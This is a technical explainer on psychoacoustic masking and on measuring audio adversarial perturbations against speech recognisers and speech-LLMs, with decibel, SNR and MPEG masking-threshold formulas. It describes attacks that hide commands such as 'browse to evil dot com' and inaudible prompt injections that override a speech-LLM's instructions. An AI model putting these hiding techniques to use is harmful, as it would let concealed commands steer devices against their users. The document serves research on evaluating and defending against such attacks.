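# Psychoacoustic Masking and the Measurement of Imperceptible Audio Perturbations

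## What it means for a change to a recording to be imperceptible

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or one the attacker chose. In audio, the alteration is usually a faint extra signal, called the perturbation, added to an ordinary recording. Much of the research concerns speech recognisers, which turn speech into text, and papers in the field often describe the perturbation as imperceptible. That is a claim about human hearing, which researchers have studied experimentally since the 1930s.

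Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser that Mozilla published. Their demonstration page includes two recordings that a person hears as the same spoken sentence, but DeepSpeech transcribes one as "without the dataset the article is useless" and the other as "okay google browse to evil dot com". According to the page, the difference between the recordings is subtle, but visitors will hear it if they listen closely. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, shaped the added signal so that the speech itself would mask it. In one of their pairs, they aimed to make a recogniser called Lingvo transcribe a sentence about a stranger entering a supper room as one about green stalks and leaves.

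Researchers write x for the original recording, δ (delta) for the perturbation and x + δ for the altered recording. Whether anyone can hear δ depends on its strength, what x contains at that moment, and what the listener is doing.

### Samples, decibels and sound pressure

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, which are readings of the microphone signal taken at regular intervals. Carlini and Wagner used 16,000 samples per second, the usual rate for speech recognition, and stored each one as a signed 16-bit integer, a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. At that rate, five seconds of speech is 80,000 samples. The perturbation is another 80,000 numbers, mostly much smaller, which the attacker adds to the samples one by one. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so these files stop at 8,000 Hz. Compact discs, at 44,100 samples per second, go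 past 20,000 Hz.

The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two levels on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 10 in amplitude is 20 dB, a factor of 100 is 40 dB, and the span from the smallest non-zero 16-bit value to the largest is about 90 dB. Because the decibel is a ratio, a figure of "10 dB" has no meaning without a reference level, as Carlini and Wagner point out. They measured δ relative to x and found an average of −31 dB, roughly a thirty-fifth of the speech's amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They also write that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible, which is surely true, but the −31 dB average does not show how small it must be.

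Sound pressure level (SPL) is measured in decibels relative to 20 micropascals, the standard reference pressure for sound in air. The faintest tones people can hear are near 0 dB SPL. *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* (Painter and Spanias, 2000), a survey of how audio compression uses the science of hearing, puts the threshold of pain at about 140 dB SPL.

An audio file has no sound pressure level until someone plays it, and the same samples can come out tens of decibels apart depending on the volume control. Calculating what a listener will hear from the file alone therefore requires assuming a playback level. Painter and Spanias describe the usual convention, which assumes that a 4,000 Hz tone with an amplitude of one unit, the smallest the file can hold, arrives near 0 dB SPL. A full-scale tone then arrives near 90 dB SPL. They consider this conservative for quiet to moderate listening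 in the open air. It is less safe for someone who puts on headphones and turns the volume up, as a suspicious listener would.

### Frequency and critical bands

The samples show how the signal changes over time, but hearing depends heavily on frequency. A spectrum gives the energy of a sound at each frequency. Because speech changes many times a second, engineers cut the recording into short overlapping frames and calculate a spectrum for each, a procedure called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Qin and colleagues used frames of 2,048 samples and began a new one every 512 samples. At 16,000 samples per second, each frame lasts 128 milliseconds and its spectrum has steps of about 8 Hz. One of the models in the MPEG-1 audio standard, which includes MP3, uses frames of 512 samples at the compact-disc rate, so each lasts 12 milliseconds and has steps of 86 Hz. Longer frames separate neighbouring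 frequencies better but blur the timing. The result is a grid of time against frequency with a level in each cell, and applying the same transform to δ gives the level of the perturbation in the same cells.

The inner ear does its own, rougher frequency analysis. Sound sets off a wave along the basilar membrane, a strip inside the cochlea, and the wave peaks at a place that depends on the sound's frequency. Painter and Spanias describe the cochlea as a bank of heavily overlapping filters, each passing a limited range of frequencies, with wider ranges at higher frequencies.

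Harvey Fletcher's band-widening experiment provided much of the support for this picture. A listener tries to hear a pure tone against a band of noise centred on it while the experimenter widens the band. At first the tone has to get louder to stay audible, but beyond a certain width, widening the band further makes no difference. Carlyon (1995) summarises the result in *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* as showing that only the noise components close to the tone mask it. This result led to the model that still underlies most calculations, in which the audibility of a tone depends on how much of the competing energy passes through the ear's filter at that frequency. The model is a simplification, and Carlyon notes that exceptions to it have led researchers to other kinds of auditory processing.

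The critical band is the range of frequencies over which the ear pools energy in this way. Painter and Spanias put its width at about 100 Hz for centre frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of the centre frequency above that. Tones at 200 and 300 Hz are therefore a full band apart, while tones at 5,000 and 5,100 Hz fall well within the same band. The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, with one Bark equal to one band, and human hearing spans about 24 Bark. By the usual conversion formula, the first 1,000 Hz span eight and a half Bark, and the next 7,000 Hz, which make up the rest of a speech file's frequency range, span fewer than thirteen.

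Tables list the bands with fixed edges for engineering convenience, but the ear can centre a band on any frequency. Brian Moore and Brian Glasberg brought together later measurements to produce an alternative to the Bark scale. Its bands keep narrowing below 500 Hz, where the Bark bands stay the same width, so the choice of scale affects estimates of masking in the low part of the voice.

### Three limits of hearing

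The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a person hears a tone of a given frequency when there is no other sound. The formula that most audio software uses puts it at about 23 dB SPL for a 100 Hz tone, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB a little above 3,000 Hz, where the ear is most sensitive, and more than 50 dB by 15,000 Hz. These values are for a young listener with acute hearing, and the upper limit of hearing falls with age. Some attacks use frequencies above that limit. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, describe earlier work that carried commands on ultrasound above 20,000 Hz and relied on distortion in the microphone to shift them down to audible frequencies. Such attacks need special playback equipment and must be adapted to the particular microphone. Within the speech range, at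 ordinary volumes, the threshold in quiet leaves very little room for a perturbation.

In frequency masking, a loud sound raises the threshold for other sounds that occur at the same time at nearby frequencies, so a component well above the threshold in quiet can still go unheard. The effect extends further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones. It depends on the level of the louder sound and on whether that sound is more like noise or a tone. Painter and Spanias report a measurement in which a narrow band of noise at 80 dB SPL just hid a 76 dB tone at its centre, while a pure tone at 80 dB could hide a band of noise no louder than 56 dB. A hissing consonant should therefore mask more than a steady, tone-like vowel of equal level, and a pause between words masks almost nothing. A perturbation of constant strength is likely to be most audible in the pauses.

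In temporal masking, a sound hides quieter sounds for some 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops (post-masking) and for a much shorter time before it starts (pre-masking). *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) attributes pre-masking, which seems to violate cause and effect, to the way the auditory system processes sound. Painter and Spanias put useful pre-masking at only 1 to 2 milliseconds, and note that experimenters disagree about how long it lasts and that results depend heavily on how practiced the listeners are.

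### The same limits in MP3 files

Audio compression used these limits commercially long before anyone attacked a speech recogniser. An MP3 encoder splits the recording into short frames, finds the spectrum of each, and uses it to estimate a masking threshold, the level below which a listener will not hear an added sound at that moment and frequency. It then rounds the stored values as coarsely as it can while keeping the rounding error under the threshold. The encoder does not need to store components that fall below the threshold.

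Compact-disc audio uses 16 bits per sample in each channel, but Painter and Spanias cite estimates that about 2 bits are enough to make most material indistinguishable from the original to a listener. *Transform coding of audio signals using perceptual noise criteria* (1988), a Bell Labs paper, describes an early perceptual coder that used 4 bits per sample, or 128 kilobits per second. In a formal listening test on a wide selection of recordings, listeners could not distinguish the coded sound from the original.

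Schönherr and colleagues used the masking thresholds from MP3 compression, which normally limit rounding error, to limit a perturbation. This works because speech recognisers do not share the ear's limits. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that recognisers typically take in everything up to 8,000 Hz, while the human voice occupies roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, and that they also use components too faint for people to hear. Their defence uses the MPEG model to remove what people cannot hear before the signal reaches the recogniser, which pushes an attacker into the audible range.

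The track record of audio coders is good evidence that masking thresholds predict what listeners can hear, but weaker evidence that adversarial perturbations below those thresholds are inaudible. Coder tests involve rounding error, which isn't chosen to exploit mistakes in the estimated threshold. An attacker's optimiser searches for any change the threshold permits, so it may concentrate the perturbation in the time-frequency cells where the estimate is too high.

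### Undetectable, unnoticed, not understood

Authors use "imperceptible" for claims of quite different strength. Qin and colleagues define it strictly, to mean that people cannot tell the altered recording, x + δ, from the original, x. Painter and Spanias hold "transparent" audio coding to the same standard, even for sensitive listeners. Testing the claim requires both recordings and the score a listener would get by guessing, which is 50% on average when the task is to pick the original out of two.

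A weaker claim is that listeners who hear only x + δ, and have no reason to be suspicious, report nothing odd. Qin and colleagues asked some listeners whether a single clip contained any background noise, others which of two clips sounded more natural, and others whether two clips were identical. They think the single-clip question best represents a real attack, which is plausible because someone who receives a voice message rarely has a clean copy to compare it with. But asking about noise prompts listeners to listen for it. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on attacks against detectors of AI-generated singing, also uses separate tests for clips heard in isolation and clips compared with the original.

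Whether a change counts as imperceptible can depend on the recording it is compared with. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a perturbation that imitates the echo of a room, and measures the distortion against a reverberated copy of the recording rather than the untouched one. That comparison suits the question of whether the result passes for ordinary room sound, but a listener who also had the untouched recording might well hear the added echo.

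Another claim is that people cannot understand the hidden command. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) wanted commands that a device would obey but that the user would not understand, "or perhaps even" notice. Phones recognised their garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time and people 22% of the time, but the loudspeakers played it at about 88 dB, so anyone in the room would have heard it. Garbling also did not always make a command unintelligible, since 94% of human transcriptions of the garbled "Call 911" were correct.

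Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, mixed a synthetic voice into the soundtracks of videos at several volumes. They measured separately whether viewers noticed the voice and whether they understood it, which few authors do. At one setting, viewers noticed the voice in 69.6% of ratings and understood all its words in 4.3%, so a researcher who reported only the second number could call the voice hidden.

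Another mistake is to treat clear speech as proof that a change is imperceptible. In *GhostWord* (2026), which plants a trigger in a single word, listeners rated the altered word clear or understandable in about 95% of responses. When asked to find it among three words, with "None" as a fourth option, they succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The abstract of Schönherr and colleagues' paper reports that the altered signal was "barely distinguishable" from the original, that the target transcriptions were not audible, and that listeners still understood the original speech. Only the first of these findings bears on whether people can detect the change. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) is more explicit, stating that it aims for a recording that stays usable "rather than true imperceptibility".

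If listeners cannot detect δ when they can compare the altered recording with the original, they will not notice it without the original, and they will not make out a command inside it. But listeners who notice nothing without the original, or who cannot make out a command, may still hear δ in a direct comparison, so a claim of imperceptibility needs a comparison test. The evidence to consider before that test starts with the size of δ, although *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) warns that the standard size measures track audibility poorly. Next come the recording's masking threshold and the method an attack uses to keep δ below it. Automatic quality metrics then offer an easy check before people listen, and the listeners' answers depend on how the test was designed.

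## Measuring the size of a perturbation: Lp norms, decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

Every measure of size reduces a perturbation's thousands of samples to one number. The simplest measures are the Lp norms. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the samples' absolute values, each raised to the power p. L2 is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared samples. As p grows, the largest sample counts for more of the total, and the limit, L∞, is the largest absolute value. For the three samples 3, −4 and 0, L2 is 5 and L∞ is 4.

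### Why image research uses Lp norms

Audio researchers took these norms from work on images. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, note that image attacks first limited L2 and now more often limit L∞. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner wrote that most of the image community had settled on Lp metrics, "despite some debate".

Lp norms suit images because pixel brightness runs over a fixed scale, usually 0 to 255, and most pictures fill a good part of it, so a limit of 8 steps means much the same from one picture to another. A small limit also hides the change in practice. Qin and colleagues write that minimising Lp distortion on an image yields one that looks identical to the original, but that the same procedure fails on audio.

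L∞ is also easy to enforce. In the standard attack, projected gradient descent, the attacker finds the direction of change in each pixel that increases the model's error and moves every pixel a small step that way. If a pixel's total change exceeds the limit, ε (epsilon), the attacker cuts it back to ε. Repeating these steps many times produces an adversarial example within the limit. The method works unchanged on audio samples, which helps explain why audio papers still use L∞ limits.

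An audio file has a fixed scale, but recordings use very different amounts of it. Someone speaking close to the microphone may peak at a sample value of 20,000 and someone across the room at 500. An L∞ limit of 100 is half a per cent of the close speaker's peak and a fifth of the distant speaker's. The listener will turn up the volume to hear the distant speaker, which also makes the perturbation louder.

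L∞ also does not depend on how many samples change. Changing one sample by 100 in a one-second recording of 16,000 samples adds a single faint click. Changing every sample by +100 or −100 gives the same L∞ but 16,000 times the energy, which is 42 dB more. L2 includes every sample, but it grows with the length of the recording, so ten seconds of hiss have about three times the L2 of one second of the same hiss.

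### A decibel measure built on L∞

Carlini and Wagner dealt with the difference in recording levels by measuring both signals in decibels and subtracting:

dB(x) = max over i of 20·log10|x_i|

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

The difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so dB_x(δ) is 20·log10 of the perturbation's largest absolute value divided by the recording's. This is the L∞ norm of δ relative to the peak of x, in decibels. Carlini and Wagner describe the Lp metrics used in image research and write that they follow the same convention for audio.

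If a perturbation's largest change is 100, dB_x(δ) is −40 dB against a recording that peaks at 10,000 (a ratio of one hundredth) and −20 dB against one that peaks at 1,000 (a ratio of one tenth). The L∞ norm is 100 in both cases, so a raw L∞ limit does not distinguish them. But the rescaling depends on a single sample of x, its peak. A single cough that peaks at 10,000 in the quieter recording would lower the figure from −20 to −40 dB, although the perturbation and the rest of the recording have not changed.

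Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 100 test recordings of Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten target phrases for each. The mean distortion was −31 dB, but it varied widely, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. At −15 dB the perturbation's peak is nearly a fifth of the speech's, and at −45 dB it is less than a hundredth.

They then lowered the mean to −38 dB by changing the loss function, which the optimiser tries to minimise. The original loss kept falling as correct characters became more certain, whereas the new one stopped falling once the target character scored highest. However, the resulting examples work reliably only against a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely character at each step. Against a beam-search decoder, which compares whole candidate transcriptions, the output often moved towards the target phrase without matching it.

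Harder attacks required larger perturbations. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, and attacks that reached this limit had a mean distortion of −18 dB. Making five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech required a distortion of −20 dB. Making the recogniser output nothing was easier, with distortion below −45 dB. Each extra character in the target phrase added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Making the perturbation robust to random noise added about 10 dB, and making it robust to MP3 compression added about 15 dB.

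All these figures measure how much change it took to fool one recogniser of that time, not what a person hears, and Qin and colleagues later found that listeners could hear the perturbations. Even so, other papers adopted Carlini and Wagner's comparison of −31 dB to the difference between the noise of a quiet room and a person talking. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) repeated it for −32 dB, and *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) described perturbations above −29 dB as more audible than the noise of a quiet room. The comparison is loose, because it sets a ratio of two peak samples beside a difference between two sound pressure levels. It also doesn't show that a perturbation is inaudible, because people can hear the noise of a quiet room when no one is talking.

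Neekhara and colleagues searched for a single perturbation that would make DeepSpeech mistranscribe almost any recording. They set L∞ limits between 100 and 400 and reported the mean dB_x for each. On the test recordings, a limit of 100 gave −41.86 dB, 200 gave −35.84 dB and 400 gave −29.82 dB. Each doubling of the limit adds 6.02 dB because the recordings, and therefore their peaks, stay the same. These figures imply a typical peak of about 12,400. Once the L∞ limit is known, the decibel figure adds information only about the recordings.

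The final perturbation can also be much smaller than the limit set on it. Hussain and colleagues started their attacks at an L∞ of 500, which they call "fairly perceptible", and cut the limit by a fifth every time an attack succeeded. Against an undefended DeepSpeech, the perturbations ended at an average L∞ of 81, or −45.3 dB, so reporting only the starting limit can overstate the final perturbation by a factor of six. One of their defences rebuilds the speech from a coarse version of its spectrum before transcribing it. To break that defence, they had to raise the limit to 4,000, and the perturbations averaged 2,461, or −15.1 dB.

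### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power instead of peaks:

SNR = 10·log10(P_x / P_δ)

P is the mean of the squared samples, and its square root is the root mean square (rms) amplitude. A higher SNR means a relatively weaker perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation's rms amplitude is a tenth of the recording's, at 40 dB it is a hundredth, and at 0 dB the two are equal. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the formula as 20·log10 of the ratio of the recording's L2 norm to the perturbation's, which is equivalent because the length of the recording cancels. SNR therefore measures the L2 norm of δ relative to the recording, as dB_x does for the L∞ norm, but with the opposite sign.

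Carlini and Wagner's measure and SNR can give very different decibel figures for the same perturbation. Suppose some speech peaks at 10,000 and has an rms of 1,000, and a perturbation is +100 or −100 at every sample, roughly the pattern that clipping to an L∞ limit tends to produce. Carlini and Wagner's measure compares peaks and gives −40 dB, which places the perturbation 40 dB below the speech. SNR compares rms levels and gives 20 dB, which places it only 20 dB below. The figures differ because the speech has peaks far above its rms level and the perturbation does not.

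Some authors use "decibels" for the power ratio. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (Tay, Ng and colleagues, 2021) defines distortion as ten times the logarithm of a ratio of sound intensities. It is a different paper from Carlini and Wagner's, which has the same main title. Tay, Ng and colleagues played each sentence backwards and mixed it into the original, first at equal level and then 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB lower. Their −15 dB is an SNR of 15 dB and is not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's −15 dB.

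Tay and colleagues also report cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two signals have the same shape. With the reversed speech at equal level, it was 0.99993, but the seven people who transcribed the recordings had a word error rate of 77%, against 7% for clean speech. In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their altered recordings as "over 99.9% similar" to the originals. That figure fits a −31 dB average, which is a power ratio of about 0.08%. By the same calculation, a recording with hiss at an SNR of 20 dB is 99% similar to the original. If the speech arrives at 60 dB SPL, the hiss arrives at 40 dB SPL, which is far above the threshold in quiet and easy to hear in the pauses.

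In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to an Lp limit, arguing that the ear responds to energy and not to the size of individual samples. This is a fair criticism of L∞, which gives a click and a continuous buzz the same value if their peaks are equal. But it only partly justifies SNR, because the ear pools energy within a critical band and over a short time, while SNR pools it over all frequencies and the whole recording.

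SNR can also make a harmless change look very large. If someone flips the sign of every sample in a recording, practically no listener will notice, but δ is then −2x, which has twice the amplitude of the speech, and the SNR is −6 dB. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that shifting audio by a few milliseconds can also produce a very large mean squared error (P_δ in the formula) with almost no loss of intelligibility.

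"SNR" has a second meaning in this literature. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their attacks in conditions up to "70 dB SNR", where the noise is the background sound already mixed with the speech, so the figure does not measure the size of the perturbation.

### Segmental SNR

Segmental SNR partly corrects the problem of pooling over the whole recording. It divides the recording into short frames, calculates each frame's SNR in decibels, and averages the results.

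A recording can have a high overall SNR but a low SNR in its quiet passages. Suppose a recording has one second of speech at an rms of 1,000 and one near-silent second at an rms of 10, and noise with an rms of 10 is added throughout. The speech has a power of 1,000,000 and the near-silence a power of 100, so the recording's average power is 500,050. The noise has a power of 100, so the power ratio is about 5,000 and the overall SNR is about 37 dB. The SNR is 40 dB in the speech second but 0 dB in the near-silent second, where the noise is as strong as the recording. The segmental SNR is the average of these two values, 20 dB.

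The overall signal-to-noise ratio is high because the loud second supplies nearly all the signal power, which is averaged over both seconds. In the quiet second, the noise doubles the power of the background, a rise of 3 dB, and a listener has a good chance of hearing it begin if its character differs from the background's.

In segmental SNR, a completely silent frame has a signal power of zero and an SNR of minus infinity, so engineers usually clamp each frame's SNR to a range such as −10 to 35 dB. Clamping lowers the result in the example from 20 to 17.5 dB. Averaging can still hide a bad frame among many good ones, so the lowest frame values are worth reporting separately. Segmental SNR also ignores how the signal and the perturbation are distributed across frequency.

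An ordinary SNR depends on the stretch of audio used to calculate it, for the same reason. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, the attack perturbs a three-second window, and Xie and colleagues calculate the SNR against the speech in that window only. If they had used a whole twelve-second recording of steady level, the same perturbation would have had an SNR 6 dB higher.

### When a better SNR goes with a worse fit to hearing

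Schönherr and colleagues state that SNR is not a sufficient measure of perceptible noise. They preferred φ (phi), the average amount, in decibels, by which the perturbation exceeds the recording's masking threshold. They also reported SNR so that they could compare their results with the figures published by the developers of CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs.

The attack's masking offset is the number of decibels by which the perturbation may exceed the threshold. The results below are for different offsets, with φ taken from the speech recordings after 500 rounds of optimisation.

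| Masking offset | SNR (higher = less noise) | φ (lower = less above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold applied | 15.88 dB | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 17.93 dB | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 21.76 dB | 5.49 dB |
| 0 dB | 19.38 dB | 3.05 dB |

CommanderSong's SNR was 15.32 dB. Going from no threshold to a 20 dB offset improved both SNR and φ. Tightening the offset from 20 dB to 0 dB worsened the SNR by more than 2 dB but improved φ from 5.49 to 3.05 dB. Choosing by SNR would therefore favour the 20 dB version, even though its perturbation goes further above the threshold. The two measures are not perfectly comparable, because the SNR figures cover only successful attacks and the φ figures cover every recording in the test set. Listeners also rated the 0 dB version slightly higher on average, though the difference from the 20 dB version was not significant.

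For a given recording, SNR depends only on the perturbation's total level, so a perturbation that exceeds the masking threshold can have a better SNR than one that stays below it. Suppose a recording has only two time-frequency cells, with masking thresholds of 60 dB and 20 dB. A perturbation of 55 dB in the loud cell and 15 dB in the quiet cell stays under both thresholds, and its total level is 55 dB. A perturbation of 40 dB in each cell has a total level of only 43 dB, so its SNR is 12 dB better, but it exceeds the threshold in the quiet cell by 20 dB.

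### Whether decibels and SNR replaced Lp norms

The decibel measure dB_x is a rescaled L∞ norm and SNR is a rescaled L2 norm, so audio researchers have moved away from Lp norms less than is commonly said. Plain L∞ limits also remain common. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) compare eleven attack methods, including their own, and class eight of them as constrained by traditional Lp norms. They say that a suitable limit is much harder to define for audio than for images. They list decibel distortion, SNR and the quality metric PESQ as the limits in use, and report that most of the resulting audio still contains harsh noise.

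Recent papers often use the L∞ norm to set the strength of an attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) considered ε values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for its baseline attacks, and chose the one that most damaged transcription while scores from three automatic predictors of speech quality stayed above 2.5. This was 0.02, the largest value, so the quality requirement did not force a smaller choice.

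These small decimals come from software that stores samples as values between −1 and 1 instead of as 16-bit integers. On the 16-bit scale, 0.02 is about 655, above the 500 that Hussain and colleagues call fairly perceptible. The next table puts typical limits on one scale. Hussain and colleagues give a maximum of 100 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 400 for the attacks by Neekhara and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues.

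| L∞ limit (16-bit scale) | On a −1 to 1 scale | dB_x, recording peaks at 10,000 | dB_x, recording peaks at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | −40 dB | −20 dB |
| 400 | 0.012 | −28 dB | −8 dB |
| 500 | 0.015 | −26 dB | −6 dB |
| 655 | 0.02 | −24 dB | −4 dB |

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes a short noise-like clip that overrides the instructions of a language model that takes speech as input. The researchers set an L∞ limit of 0.02 on the clip and write that this keeps it effectively undetectable to listeners. The limit gives weak support for that claim. The clip plays before the speech, so no simultaneous sound masks it. If a full-scale tone reaches the listener at about 90 dB SPL, the usual assumption, a tone with a peak amplitude of 0.02 would be at about 56 dB SPL. The clip may well be quieter, since the researchers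 describe its energy as low and sparse, but the limit does not guarantee this.

SNR is most often used to limit the size of a perturbation. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie and colleagues scale each perturbation to an SNR of 20 dB so that every attack they compare has the same energy. SNR works well for this purpose, and the comparison shows that their attack does far more damage than white noise of equal power. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit of 27 dB. They use it instead of a fixed Lp limit and say it ensures that perturbations are nearly imperceptible.

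Nafez and colleagues enforce an L∞ limit. They divide the rms of the recording by the amplitude ratio that corresponds to 27 dB, about 22.4, and allow no sample of the perturbation to exceed the result. For a recording with an rms of 1,000, the limit is about 45. This guarantees an SNR of at least 27 dB, because the rms of a signal cannot exceed its largest sample. Unlike a fixed limit, this one also adapts to the level of each recording.

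But the rule does not adapt within a recording. In the two-second example above, the rms over both seconds is 707, so the limit is about 32. A perturbation that stays at that limit throughout meets the 27 dB budget, but in the near-silent second, where the recording's rms is 10, it is 10 dB stronger than the background. Unlike a plain SNR budget, the rule also stops an attacker from moving energy out of the pauses and into the loud vowels, where speech could mask it.

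SNR can also be purely descriptive. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* uses it to report the size of the finished perturbations, alongside two measures of speech quality and intelligibility. Jin and colleagues leave SNR out of their work on AudioShield, a system that protects conversations from automatic transcription by converting speech into a compact numerical code, altering the code and rebuilding the audio from it. They consider SNR unsuitable because they add no noise to the original recording. They still use the L∞ norm, with a limit of 0.5 on each value in the altered code. This limit has no meaning in decibels, because the rebuilding step determines how a change in the code will sound.

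### How much room an attack needs

Whether a norm limit is good enough may depend on the attacker's goal. Schwarzer and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that norm-limited perturbations can be imperceptible in easier attacks, such as fooling a system that checks a speaker's identity, making a recogniser produce any wrong transcription, or changing a single word. They also cite later work indicating that these perturbations may not be capable of the harder task of making a recogniser output a whole chosen sentence. That task requires the perturbation to control a long series of the recogniser's decisions, and a limit low enough to keep it inaudible in the pauses may make it too weak in the rest of the recording.

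Carlini and Wagner's figures broadly agree with this. A target of silence needed a perturbation under −45 dB, ordinary sentences −31 dB and the maximum text density −18 dB. Other results complicate it. Hussain and colleagues reached −45.3 dB against an undefended DeepSpeech with chosen phrases, although they drew these from a list of four, one of which was just "hey google". Neekhara and colleagues only wanted wrong transcriptions, which should be easy, but their perturbation had to work on recordings that weren't used to make it. It needed an L∞ of 300, about −32 dB, to succeed on 89% of them. The size of perturbation an attack needs also depends on the recogniser, its defences and the number of recordings that one perturbation must cover.

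Qin and colleagues, who targeted full sentences, used the L∞ norm only in the first stage of their attack. They found it hard to push a large perturbation below the masking threshold directly, so they first searched for one that fooled the recogniser within a shrinking L∞ limit. Then they dropped that limit and constrained the perturbation only by the masking threshold. This let it grow loud wherever the speech was loud enough to cover it, which a single limit for the whole recording does not allow.

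## Calculating the frequency-masking threshold

A recording's masking threshold has one value, in decibels, for each frame and frequency. Qin and colleagues give the full calculation in an appendix, and a reader can repeat it in a spreadsheet for a single masker, a louder sound that hides a quieter one. They took the calculation from a textbook on audio watermarking, the practice of hiding an identifying signal in a recording. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) describes the calculation as a simplified form of the psychoacoustic model in the MPEG audio standard.

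### What an MPEG encoder calculates

MPEG-1 includes two psychoacoustic models. Painter and Spanias explain model 1. The standard recommends it for Layers I and II, which are simpler than MP3. The encoder sorts each frame's spectrum into tone-like and noise-like maskers. A peak counts as tone-like if it is at least 7 dB above the bins a few steps away on either side. The encoder adds up the remaining energy in each critical band and treats the sum as one noise masker. It drops maskers below the threshold in quiet and keeps only the stronger of any two within half a Bark of each other. Then it calculates how much each remaining masker raises the threshold at other frequencies and adds up the contributions.

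The encoder also divides the sound into 32 subbands of equal width. In each subband, it subtracts the lowest point of the masking threshold from the signal level. The result, called the signal-to-mask ratio, is how many decibels below the signal the rounding noise in that subband must stay, and the encoder allocates its bits accordingly.

Model 2, which the standard recommends for MP3, estimates how well earlier frames predict each component, because steady tones are more predictable than noise. It then sets the amount of masking on a sliding scale from tone to noise instead of sorting maskers into two classes. Qin and colleagues follow the steps of model 1.

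### From samples to sound levels

The calculation starts from the STFT, with N = 2,048 samples in each frame and frequency bins numbered from k = 0 to 1,024. The frequency of bin k is

f = k·f_s / N

where f_s is the sampling rate. At 16,000 samples per second, bin 128 falls exactly on 1,000 Hz. A Hann window fades each frame in and out before the transform, so that the cut edges add fewer false frequencies.

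If s_x(k) is the value of the recording's spectrum in bin k, the level in that bin is

p_x(k) = 10·log10(|s_x(k)/N|²)

This level has no physical reference. The next formula supplies one by shifting all the levels so that the strongest bin reads 96 dB, which the later steps treat as a sound pressure level:

P_x(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_x(k)

Here max p_x is the level of the strongest bin. The figure of 96 dB comes from the MPEG standard and matches the range of a 16-bit sample, which has 65,536 possible values. The perturbation receives the same shift:

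P_δ(k) = 96 − max p_x + p_δ(k)

The shift depends on the strongest bin of the speech, so δ keeps its true level relative to the speech. If the formula used δ's own strongest bin, that bin would always be at 96 dB, no matter how faint δ was.

### Finding the maskers

A bin must pass three tests to count as a masker. It must be a local peak, at least as strong as the bins on either side:

P_x(k−1) ≤ P_x(k) ≥ P_x(k+1)

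It must reach the threshold in quiet, and it must be the strongest peak within 0.5 Bark. The usual formula for the threshold in quiet, written ATH for "absolute threshold of hearing", is

ATH(f) = 3.64·(f/1000)^(−0.8) − 6.5·exp(−0.6·(f/1000 − 3.3)²) + 0.001·(f/1000)^4

with f in hertz and the result in dB SPL. The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies, the second makes the dip near 3,300 Hz, and the third raises it steeply at high frequencies. At 1,000 Hz the formula gives 3.37 dB, the same as the value in MPEG's table. MPEG then lowers the whole curve by 12 dB for encoders that use 96 kilobits per second or more per channel. Qin and colleagues leave out this margin.

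The 0.5 Bark test can be interpreted in two ways. MPEG slides a window half a Bark wide along the spectrum. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Guo and Xie, 2020) uses the same procedure to attack a speaker recognition system, but its formula covers half a Bark on each side of each masker, a range twice as wide. The wider range leaves fewer maskers, so the threshold is slightly lower.

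The level of a masker, P_m, is the combined power of its bin and the two neighbouring bins:

P_m = 10·log10(10^(P_x(k−1)/10) + 10^(P_x(k)/10) + 10^(P_x(k+1)/10))

The Hann window spreads a pure tone over three bins, and this sum gathers its energy again.

### How far each masker reaches

The next step measures distance in Bark, using the formula

b(f) = 13·arctan(0.76·f/1000) + 3.5·arctan((f/7500)²)

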